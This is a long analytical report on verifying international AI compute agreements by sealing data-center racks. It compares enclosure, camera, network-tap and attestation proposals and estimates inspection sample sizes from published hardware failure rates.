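| Tray of 4 accelerators | 36,000 | 4 | Cables between trays stay outside |
| Rack | 2,000 | 72 | More frequent repairs inside |
| Room of 100 racks | 20 | 7,200 | Staff have to work inside |

The rack looks like a reasonable compromise because the cables that join its accelerators stay inside the enclosure. Inspectors need to monitor only the cables that leave it.

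#### Openings for cooling, power and data

A server rack can't be completely closed the way a drum of plutonium can, because its heat has to escape. One of Nvidia's B200 accelerators can give off 1,200 W, so 72 of them would produce about 86 kW, as much as several dozen electric room heaters.

If fans cool the rack, air has to pass through the enclosure's wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio signals to detect any change in the foam's shape. If liquid cools the rack, pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second circuit at the boundary.

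The power supply creates a different risk. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measured an accelerator's power use 1,000 times a second could extract data from it, even if the chip was protecting that data. A meter that reports only averages is safer for the operator but gives inspectors less information.

The data cables have to stay connected for the rack to be useful, so they are the natural place for a monitoring device. An operator can also use them to change what the rack does without touching the enclosure.

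#### Seals, sensors and cameras

The simplest design would put ordinary seals on the doors and panels. Inspectors would still have to examine the whole sealing system, including any side panels that someone could unscrew. Petrie and Aarne think nuclear-style seals and cameras would be fairly easy to adapt. They acknowledge that people have defeated older seals, but doubt that anyone could tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators undetected.

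A more advanced enclosure would have a conductive mesh in its walls. Small variations in the mesh give it unique electrical properties, from which a device inside can calculate a secret key. Cutting through the wall would change those properties, so the device could no longer produce the key or sign messages to inspectors. This design needs no battery, but calculating the key may take seconds. Sensors that monitor the wall continuously can react within milliseconds, but they need a battery in case someone cuts the power.

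Some enclosures go further and destroy the accelerators if anyone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne call these enclosures "tamper-responsive". They consider tamper evidence sufficient if the aim is to check how a rack has been used. Destruction becomes useful if a government might openly break the agreement and keep using the chips.

Cameras in the aisles would show who approached each rack and whether anyone opened it. Data centers already have cameras, but inspectors would need to install their own or have the same protections that apply to nuclear cameras they share with a state. Scher and Thiergart would point the cameras at the chips to check that nobody adds, removes or modifies them or changes the connections between them.

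Inspectors could also check what passes through the building's entrances, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. A detector at the door can pick up radiation from plutonium, but an accelerator in a box of spare parts has no comparable signature, so data centers would be harder to check than nuclear stores in this respect.

#### Who makes the enclosure

The operator may worry that an enclosure built by the inspectors hides a listening device, and the inspectors may worry that one built by the operator has a hidden way in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a solution for monitoring devices that could also work for enclosures. Both sides would agree on the simplest possible design and publish it, watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random few apart. Inspectors would routinely examine a random sample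 of the enclosures in use. These checks should be fairly easy for a steel panel and much harder for anything that contains a chip.

### Where the proposals place their trust

Under all the proposals, inspectors need physical access to data centers, at least at first. The proposals differ mainly in which components inspectors could rely on once only the operator has access to them.

Baker adapts nuclear accounting most directly. Inspectors would treat accelerators as declared items, check random samples for diversion and tampering, and use cameras between inspections. Checks on AI training itself would depend on features built into the accelerators. Wasil and colleagues list data center inspections as one of ten methods, and think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training. Both approaches therefore rely on the chips, which are the component inspectors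 are least able to examine.

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often replace technology that isn't ready. If nobody trusts a chip to report its own location, inspectors can visit it and leave a camera.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use external devices, and three use people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They list cameras only as a supplement, their category for measures that are narrow in scope or that a state could clearly get around. But they are asking whether each measure could verify an agreement on its own, and a camera that protects a more informative device doesn't have to meet that standard.

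Petrie and Aarne would put a small "guarantee processor" in the enclosure with the accelerator to monitor it and report only whether it had followed the rules. Harack and colleagues also want to place simple, trusted hardware at the boundary, but at several levels, so that a cheat would have to defeat the monitoring of both a group of racks and the whole building.

In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that two rival governments each use their own processors and compare the results. Cankaya rejects the idea of a chip that both governments could trust. Both sides would have to inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as glass fibers that split a beam of light. Seals would be just one layer of protection, since Cankaya doubts that anyone can soon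 guarantee tamper evidence against a highly capable state without guarding the equipment.

| Proposal | What inspectors would protect | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Accelerators on a declared list | Features built into the accelerators |
| Wasil and colleagues | Data centers and their hardware | Activity logs in the chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Accelerators and limits on their connections | Inspectors, cameras and networking equipment |
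| Baker and colleagues | Chips, network taps and sensors | No single layer |
| Harack and colleagues | Groups of racks and whole data centers | Simple hardware at each boundary |
| Petrie and Aarne | An accelerator or group of accelerators with a guarantee processor | The guarantee processor and enclosure |
| Cankaya | Network taps and a small auditing facility | Each side's own processors and guarded premises |

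Cankaya's approach relies on the fewest assumptions about chips but needs the most physical security. That suits rival major powers, which can afford guards and specialized hardware. Friendlier states might reasonably trust the chips more and save the expense.

### What exists and what is still a design

None of these proposals describes a working system in which inspectors have sealed AI racks and relied on the seals at a later visit. Many parts of such a system exist, but mostly in other fields.

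Companies sell small tamper-responsive enclosures for chips that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the main US security standard, FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. These devices need to shed far less heat than an AI rack does. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors accelerators by measuring their power use in fine detail, and an early enclosure that detects intrusion by radio, which researchers had tested only with metal probes. They think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate how much defeating each device would cost.

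Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, are ordinary commercial products. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap and record the traffic on its Frankfurt network. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. It runs on a programmable switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version hardwired into simpler circuits, which nobody has made. Engineers still have to test whether simple optical splitters work on the fastest links between accelerators.

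Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems. They expect that states could circumvent the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, though their reliability is unclear.

The published estimates of readiness depend heavily on how much new hardware a measure requires:

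| Measure | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the number and identity of chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Joint monitoring of a data center's perimeter and entrances | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-evident chips, including seals and video | 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| A location-checking processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
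| Monitoring hardware built into most accelerators used for advanced AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

For the last estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs. They then use projections by the research group Epoch AI to add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. Equipment that inspectors can add to existing racks avoids the second wait, so most of the recent work concentrates on it.

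These are the authors' judgments about what serious effort could achieve, not forecasts. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That date looks very optimistic for any system meant to withstand a government, because Cankaya was still listing basic engineering questions about taps in 2026.

### What an intact seal cannot show

Suppose inspectors seal a rack on Monday while it is running a chatbot. On Tuesday, the operator sends new software through the network cable, and the rack starts training a prohibited model. On Friday, the seal is intact and the cameras have recorded an empty aisle. Inspectors can conclude that the rack still contains the same 72 accelerators, but they have no evidence of what those accelerators did.

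A state can misuse an AI accelerator without opening the enclosure around it. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem with a sealed drum of plutonium, because a state has to open the drum to use what's inside.

#### When wiring limits the work

There is one useful exception, because some computations are practical only with certain wiring. Accelerators that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. A group could still run a model for users but would be of little use in a large training run.

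A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much more bandwidth groups of accelerators need to train a model together than to produce text. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, each taking 4 bytes. Those 3.2 million bits a second would use less than 1% of a link that carries a billion bits a second. Suppose instead that several groups are training a model with a trillion parameters, and each must send a 2-byte correction for every parameter after each step. Sending a group's corrections over the same link would take about 4.4 hours. If the computation in each step took 10 seconds, the accelerators would spend almost all their time waiting.

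Inspectors who sealed the wiring and network equipment could therefore rule out this kind of training without seeing any code. But the limit only works if training methods stay much as they are. Researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication, and an operator who reduced communication 1,600-fold could keep up with the computation in this example. A strict limit would also block legitimate services that send images or video.

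#### Questions that need other evidence

For most other rules about computation, inspectors would need devices that record or test what the accelerators do.

| Question | Evidence | How the enclosure helps |
|---|---|---|
| Are the same accelerators still there? | Seals, cameras and identity checks | Directly |
| Has anyone changed the wiring? | Seals, cameras and inspection | Directly |
| What data entered and left? | Network taps | Prevents undetected bypassing of the tap |
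| What software did the machine load? | Remote attestation | Makes it harder to steal the signing key unnoticed |
| Did the rack do the work that the operator declared? | Recomputation of a sample | Protects the records used for comparison |
| Did it do other work as well? | Power meters and accounting for computing time | Protects the meters |
| Does the state have other accelerators elsewhere? | Supply-chain checks, intelligence and whistleblowers | Not at all |

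In remote attestation, a chip uses its private key to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. Inspectors can check that statement against an approved version from anywhere. Petrie and Aarne point out that software-based attestation makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop an operator from running other software that keeps no records. Nvidia also doesn't claim that its current protections withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so attestation needs an enclosure if the operator is a government with plenty of time alone with the chips.

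In Cankaya's system, a network tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of racks and calculates a hash, a short string that would no longer match if the operator later changed a single character of the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors then choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated auditing facility. Computers there check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and test whether it was allowed.

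Recomputing a small sample can be enough to catch a large violation. If an operator ran 1,000 prohibited jobs among a million, inspectors who recomputed 3,000 jobs at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the prohibited ones. If it ran a single prohibited job, the chance would be 0.3%. The software in the auditing facility would also have to recognize the job as prohibited, which may be hard when the rule concerns the purpose of a conversation.

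Recomputation works best if the same job always gives exactly the same answer, but different accelerators often round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that achieved identical results on several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the calculations. Without identical results, inspectors would have to allow a margin of error, which might let an operator hide a small violation.

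Power meters can help reveal work that the operator hasn't declared. If the declared jobs should have used about half of a rack's capacity and the meter shows it running at full capacity, inspectors have reason to ask questions. The meters need to be precise, because a 5% error across the data center would be equivalent to 100 racks, or 7,200 accelerators. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over several months, so a violation of that size could fall within the error.

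#### How the enclosure and the devices protect each other

An operator could defeat a tap by running a second cable around it or replacing it with a copy. The enclosure and cameras would make this difficult to hide. The devices can also help protect the enclosure. Harack and colleagues suggest sending each important device an encrypted challenge every few seconds. If someone removed a device to work on it, the missing replies would show when the interruption happened.

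This arrangement makes a silent failure more serious than it would be in a plutonium store. A seal that fails silently on a drum leaves inspectors unsure of that drum alone. If someone opens a rack without leaving a trace and alters its tap, every later record from that tap becomes suspect, even if nobody opens the rack again. Cankaya answers that the intruder would have to make the tap produce false records that survive later recomputation, and make other devices from different manufacturers do the same. That is much harder than switching the tap off, but a government could practice on an exact replica first.

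Visible failures also have a different effect. If a tap stops working for a week, inspectors can open the rack, check the hardware and seal it again, but they can't tell from the hardware what it computed that week. As with Iran's centrifuges, they would have only the operator's records.

Inspectors could at least make sure that no data from the gap remained in the machines. They would fill all the memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it, so that a machine with something else in its memory couldn't answer in time. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of racks and hours for its storage drives. Experiments are at an early stage. The method would give inspectors a new starting point, but the operator might already have copied a prohibited model somewhere else.

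### Secrecy, spying and access

Operators would have good reasons to object to this. A data center may contain a company's most valuable models, its customers' conversations and sometimes military secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments might one day guard AI code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

Baker replies that states have accepted similar intrusions before. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their civil nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspectors worked under escort. This is a good precedent for letting foreigners into a sensitive building, but a weaker one for letting them monitor the computers inside, because someone who copied a model's files would have the model itself, whereas an inspector doesn't learn how to build a missile by counting them.

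Tamper-evident hardware has an advantage because a seal on a rack door records nothing about the data inside. Harack and colleagues claim that most tamper-evident measures would have no effect on the operator's security. That seems right for passive seals but less clearly so for sensors, since their report also warns that time-stamped sound or electromagnetic readings could help an enemy locate a military site.

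Network taps worry operators more because they handle the actual data. Cankaya would let the operator see everything that a tap sends out, by splitting the optical fiber and giving each side a copy. The operator would calculate the same hashes from its own data and check that they matched. It would also convert the message to an electrical signal and back before passing it on, to remove any signal hidden in the light itself. The inspectors would get a copy of the result, so they could tell if the operator had altered the message.

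Even then, a dishonest device could leak one bit of information by deliberately producing a wrong answer, because the error itself would be a signal. The two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate and how to investigate them, since a mismatch could come from either a software bug or cheating.

The proposals differ on where to examine the operator's data. Harack and colleagues would send it in encrypted form to a data center in neutral territory and delete it after the tests. Cankaya would keep it inside the operator's own building, in an isolated facility that might need only three racks. Each side would bring its own computers, and nothing would leave until the computers' answers matched. Operators would probably prefer the second plan because their data would stay on site, but inspectors would have to protect their computers on the premises of the party they suspect.

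Operators might also fear sabotage, especially from an enclosure that can destroy its contents. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 accelerator at about $30,000, so a false alarm that destroyed 72 of them would cost more than $2 million. If this happened to one rack in a thousand each year, the data center would lose two racks a year. With a tamper-evident enclosure, a false alarm leads to an inspection and the rack keeps working. The enclosure also gives a foreign government no power to shut down the data center. This seems a strong reason for an agreement between rivals to start with tamper-evident enclosures and leave out those that destroy their contents.

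Cankaya thinks the monitoring would have to cost less than 10% of what the hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators might normally tolerate 1% to 2%, and perhaps 20% if governments were strongly committed.

The most practical objection is that operators need to open racks to replace faulty accelerators, cables and cooling parts, whereas a drum of plutonium can stay shut for years. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that a rack can keep working after a few failures. Working around a failed accelerator is easier in racks like the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in systems where each chip passes data to its neighbors and a single failure can disrupt the rest. Spares can postpone an opening, but operators would still have to open the enclosure for other repairs, such as fixing a leaking pipe.

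## How many sealed racks would still need inspection

Technicians have to open racks to repair them, so a sealed data center would lose continuity of knowledge one rack at a time even if the operator never cheated. The nuclear sample-size formula gives an idea of how much inspection the seals would still save.

Suppose a data center has 2,000 racks of 72 accelerators each, and an agreement is meant to detect the removal or alteration of 10 whole racks, or 720 accelerators. With N = 2,000 and r = 10, inspectors would have to inspect 412 racks at the high verification level, 134 at the medium level and 45 at the low level. Without seals, they would have to inspect 412 racks at every visit to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation. If every rack had an intact seal, 45 would be enough, provided that containment and surveillance (C/S) would reveal at least 87.5% of such violations.

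### The missing threshold

Nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the significant quantity (SQ). The figure of 10 racks is arbitrary, and the sample size depends heavily on it.

| Racks removed or altered | Accelerators | High level | Medium level | Low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 360 | 739 | 259 | 88 |
| 10 | 720 | 412 | 134 | 45 |
| 28 | 2,016 | 158 | 49 | 16 |
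| 100 | 7,200 | 46 | 14 | 5 |

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as starting at thousands of chips, and 2,000 accelerators would take 28 racks. At that threshold, inspectors would need to make only 158 inspections if no racks were sealed, so seals could save at most 142 inspections.

The SQ for plutonium rests on weapon physics, which doesn't change, but an AI threshold would need regular revision because newer accelerators do more work. If a new accelerator were twice as fast, negotiators might halve the threshold to five racks, which would raise the high-level sample from 412 to 739.

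Taking one accelerator from each of 720 racks would be easier to detect than taking the same number by removing whole racks. Inspectors can count accelerators exactly, so checking just seven random racks would give them about a 96% chance of finding one missing. This reasoning doesn't extend to alterations, because an altered accelerator is much harder to recognize than a missing one.

### What ordinary servicing does to the sample

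Suppose technicians open each rack 0.2 times a month on average, or once every five months. In three months they would open racks 1,200 times, some of them more than once. If the openings fall at random, each rack has a probability of e^(−0.6), or about 55%, of staying shut. Technicians would therefore open about 902 different racks.

Inspectors could treat those 902 racks as a separate stratum, like the containers with broken seals in the nuclear store, and inspect 186 of them at the high level. The other 1,098 racks would stay at the low level and need 25 inspections, for a total of 211. Seals would save 367 inspections if nobody opened a rack, but only 201 with ordinary servicing.

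Seals save fewer inspections as the time between visits grows. After one month, technicians would have opened about 363 racks, and inspectors would need to do 112 inspections, 73% fewer than without seals. After a year, technicians would have opened 1,819 racks, and inspectors would need to do 379 inspections, 8% fewer than without seals.

### What published failure data suggest

The rate of 0.2 is an assumption. Published data on large AI clusters mostly count interruptions or failures rather than the number of times technicians opened a rack, but they can be converted to a rate for 72 accelerators:

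- Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators. If each server holds eight accelerators, that is about 0.6 interruptions a month per 72.
- Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with eight accelerators each, or about 1.3 a month per 72.
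- SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a cost model, assumes 149 interruptions a month for 5,184 accelerators at a top-tier provider, or about 2.1 a month per 72.

Many of these events wouldn't require anyone to open a rack. Meta's interruptions included software bugs and operating system faults that usually cleared after a reboot. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes, and the standard remedy for each was a reset, reboot or restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified about 55,000 incidents at the company by symptom and labeled fewer than 1% as accelerator memory errors, unavailable accelerators or disk faults. However, some of the 36% labeled as errors in the accelerators' software platform may have had hardware causes.

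*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites estimates that a restart on the same hardware is enough to recover from 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of 256 accelerators. If those shares held for Meta's interruptions, and each of the remaining 27% to 77% led to one opening, technicians would open each rack 0.17 to 0.48 times a month.

This range could be too high, because some of those failures needed only a hardware reset, or too low, because one fault can take several openings to fix. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs at Google, where each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. For a suspected processor fault, technicians first remove and reconnect the part, then replace it, then replace the motherboard, with hours of tests after each attempt.

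Older data from IBM give a similar range. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), about 2% of servers crashed each month on average and 5% in the worst case, mostly from faults that required physical repair. With eight accelerators per server, that is 0.18 to 0.45 crashes a month per 72 accelerators. The assumed rate of 0.2 is therefore plausible but near the low end.

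| Openings per rack per month | Basis | Racks opened in three months | Inspections needed | Inspections saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Racks in storage | 0 | 45 | 367 |
| 0.17 | Low estimate | 799 | 192 | 220 |
| 0.2 | Assumed rate | 902 | 211 | 201 |
| 0.48 | High estimate | 1,526 | 325 | 87 |
| 1.3 | One opening for every failure at Lablup's rate | 1,960 | 405 | 7 |

The table assumes that failures are spread evenly across racks, but real failures cluster. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a training job. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair. If 5% of the racks accounted for half of the 1,200 openings, technicians would open only about 614 different racks, and inspectors would need to do 158 inspections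 instead of 211.

### Keeping the saving after a repair

Inspectors would not have to treat every repaired rack as unknown if they had good evidence of what happened during the repair. Each way of getting that evidence takes resources and requires them to trust someone or something new.

#### Recorded repairs and resealing

The cheapest evidence is a record of the repair, which data centers already keep for their own purposes. Nscale's *The GPU fleet that fixes itself* describes a system that directs technicians to a specific hall, rack and slot and keeps a permanent log of every repair. Inspectors could compare the log with footage from aisle cameras and investigate any opening that the log doesn't explain.

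If the logs and recordings revealed 80% of violations disguised as repairs, inspectors could sample the 902 opened racks at the medium level, which takes 61 inspections, and the total would fall from 211 to 86. But 80% may be too high, because the operator writes the log, and a camera that shows a technician replacing a tray may not show whether someone has modified the new one.

The recording of a repair covers only the repair, so unless someone reseals the rack afterwards, inspectors have to rely on the aisle cameras alone until their next visit. With about 13 openings a day, the operator's technicians would have to reseal the racks themselves. This conflicts with the nuclear rule that operators may attach a seal or remove it, but not both.

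An electronic seal linked to a camera could record both events, as with spent fuel casks. Inspectors would then rely on the camera to cover the period when the rack was open, and on the keys in both devices staying secret. They would also need an electronic seal for each rack and enough staff or software to review 400 recordings a month.

#### Witnessed repairs

If inspectors watched every repair and resealed the rack themselves, they could keep all 2,000 racks at the low level and inspect only 45. But they would have to attend 1,200 openings in three months to avoid 166 inspections. That saves time only if inspecting a rack takes more than seven times as long as watching a repair.

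Repairs could wait for a weekly visit, so inspectors wouldn't have to live on site. The average wait would be about three and a half days. If each fault put a whole rack out of use, about 47 racks, or 2.3% of the data center, would be waiting for repair at any time. SemiAnalysis reports that experienced providers keep 2% to 6% of their servers as spares, so the delay could use up much of that reserve.

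Inspectors could also attend a random sample of repairs without telling the technicians in advance which ones. This would take less staff time, but inspectors would have to stay close enough to arrive before a repair ended.

#### Sealed spare parts

Inspectors could check a stock of spare trays in advance and seal them until technicians need them. If each opening replaced one tray of four accelerators, three months of repairs would use 1,200 trays. At the H100 price of about $30,000 each, the accelerators in that stock would cost $144 million. Monthly restocking would cut the figure to $48 million.

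Inspectors also have to track the trays that come out. At this rate, 1,600 accelerators a month would leave the racks as faulty. An operator who declared working trays faulty could collect 720 accelerators in two weeks, and even inspecting every rack would not reveal this, because each would still contain the right number.

Faulty trays would therefore have to go into a sealed container until inspectors had tested them or seen them destroyed. That would complicate repairs, because IBM found that the vendor had to do most major repairs. If the trays left the site, inspectors would also have to check the vendor's workshop.

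#### Smaller sealed units

If each tray had its own seal, a repair would unseal four accelerators instead of 72. The data center has 36,000 trays, and 720 accelerators would fill 180 of them. After 1,200 openings of one tray each, technicians would have opened about 1,180 different trays. Inspectors would need to check 15 of the opened trays at the high level and 44 of the rest at the low level, for a total of 59 trays instead of 211 racks.

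This apparently enormous improvement would require the operator to fit 36,000 enclosures instead of 2,000, each with its own openings for cooling and power. The enclosures would also leave the cables between trays unprotected, so inspectors would still need a seal around the rack if the agreement limited the wiring or relied on network taps. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that problems in racks like the NVL72 can affect multiple interconnected trays, so one repair might involve several of them.

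#### Fewer openings

Operators could leave faulty hardware in place until the inspectors' next visit. If each failure disabled only one of a rack's 18 trays, waiting up to three months would take an average of 1.7% of the data center's capacity offline, which is within the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne thought operators would normally tolerate. If each failure disabled the whole rack, the average loss would be about 25%, which no operator would accept. Whether this method is practical depends almost entirely on a rack's ability to keep running with a failed tray.

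Microsoft tested an extreme version of sealing in Project Natick, which left a steel capsule of 864 servers on the seabed near Orkney for two years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Possible reasons include the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people who might bump into equipment or pull the wrong cable. Keeping people out of a rack might therefore prevent some of the failures that would otherwise require someone to open it.

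But those servers had no AI accelerators, and Microsoft could not repair them until it raised the capsule. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. Teague and colleagues think that servers used for large training runs would be much harder to seal away, because staff constantly have to reconnect optical transceivers, clean fibers and replace failed links.

Designers could put those parts outside the enclosure, but inspectors would then have more trouble protecting the network taps. The benefit might also be small. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites Alibaba data in which 0.057% of the links between servers and rack switches failed each month. At that rate, a rack with 72 links would have only 0.04 failures per month, although the figure may leave out links that work intermittently.

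Better diagnosis also helps, since each wrong guess about a fault can mean opening the rack again. Google's diagnostic software correctly identifies more faulty parts than its earlier rules did, and it reduced average repair time by 18.3% on one type of server. The compute tray in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack, described as cableless in *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), should leave technicians with fewer connections to check. Neither change requires inspectors to trust the operator more, so both sides have reason to want them.

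### How data centers differ from nuclear stores

| | Store of 500 containers | Data center of 2,000 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Rare; containers can stay shut for years | About 400 openings a month at the assumed rate |
| Repeating the measurement | Slow, with radioactive material | Quick for counting accelerators, slow for finding alterations |
| Speed of a violation | Minutes to remove a container, weeks to make weapon parts | Possibly hours to alter a rack, then up to months of prohibited use |
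| Common-cause faults | A power cut can stop the cameras, but the material stays put | A power cut can stop cameras and active enclosures; one flawed batch could cover every rack |

The ease of repeating the measurement may matter most, because seals save little if an inspection is cheap. In SemiAnalysis' cost model, 4,096 accelerators cost $5.4 million a month, so an hour of a rack's time is worth about $130. At the assumed servicing rate, seals would avoid 201 inspections every three months. If each inspection stops a rack for an hour, that would save about $26,000 of machine time and 201 hours of inspection, or $13 and six minutes per rack across 2,000 racks.

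Sealing a rack is worthwhile only if inspectors can buy, fit, check and replace the seals for less than that. Examiners in Vienna have about 12 minutes for each metal seal, so sealing racks to avoid an hour-long count would probably lose money. The case for seals is much better when inspectors have to trace cables and examine taps. If such an inspection took eight hours, the saving would rise to about $105 and 48 minutes per rack.

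Stopping one rack can disrupt far more work if it is part of a large training run. Wen and colleagues note that a single failed machine often halts the whole job and leaves thousands of other accelerators idle. Inspectors would need to let the operator move the work to spare racks first, or visit during a planned pause, without giving the operator time to cover up evidence of a violation.

As in the nuclear store, an inspection can't show what happened between visits. An operator could alter a rack's network tap, run a prohibited job for a month and restore the tap before the next visit. Inspectors who visit every three months might discover a removed rack soon enough if the dangerous use takes several months, but to detect a temporary alteration they need evidence from the time between visits.

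#### Faults that affect many racks at once

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes a survey in which half of data center operators had experienced an outage with some impact in the past three years. Power problems were the leading cause. If outages came at a steady rate, an operator would have about a 6% chance of one in any three months. This is only a rough guide, since many of the outages were minor, an operator may have several sites, and dedicated AI data centers are mostly too new for the survey to show how reliable they are.

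AI may make power problems more common, because its demand for electricity changes quickly. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that these swings are damaging equipment. If an outage outlasted the batteries in the cameras and electronic seals, inspectors would again need to do 412 inspections, unless the racks also had passive seals.

A flawed batch of enclosures would be worse, because inspectors might not know about it. Donnellan and colleagues report that shortages have led some developers to buy substitute equipment from suppliers with no track record in data centers, and that this is believed to have contributed to several failures. Manufacturers who had to produce 2,000 enclosures quickly could face similar pressures.

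Suppose half of the enclosures could be opened without leaving a trace. If inspectors learned of the flaw, they would move the affected racks to the high level, and the total would rise from 211 to about 312. If they didn't learn of it, an operator who altered 10 flawed racks that technicians had never officially opened would face only a 21% chance of detection. Buying enclosures from two manufacturers would limit the effect of such a flaw but double the number of designs to examine.

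Accelerators and other parts can also share flaws. Salpekar and colleagues traced a rising number of storage drive failures to a single firmware bug. If a fault like that required replacement parts, technicians might have to open hundreds of racks in a week, which would erase most of the saving from the seals.

### Which racks to seal

Seals save the most inspections on racks that nobody needs to open. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 racks are in storage and technicians open each of the other 1,500 at the high estimate of 0.48 times a month. Sealing only the stored racks would cut the sample from 412 to 321, saving 91 inspections. Sealing the busy racks as well would cut it to 255, saving another 66. Each seal on a stored rack would save about four times as many inspections as one on a busy rack.

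Racks that answer users' questions may fall in between. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports 18 weeks of data from a service running about 150 copies of its models. Most failures didn't require anyone to reset or replace an accelerator. If later data confirm that these racks need few repairs, they would be good candidates for sealing.

New hardware is a poor candidate for sealing at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced accelerators whose availability rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last as the operators learned to find and isolate faulty machines. Inspectors could wait until the early faults had cleared, then inspect the racks thoroughly and seal them. Before then, and in busy clusters where a simple count is enough, inspecting 412 racks at each visit may well be cheaper than maintaining 2,000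 seals.
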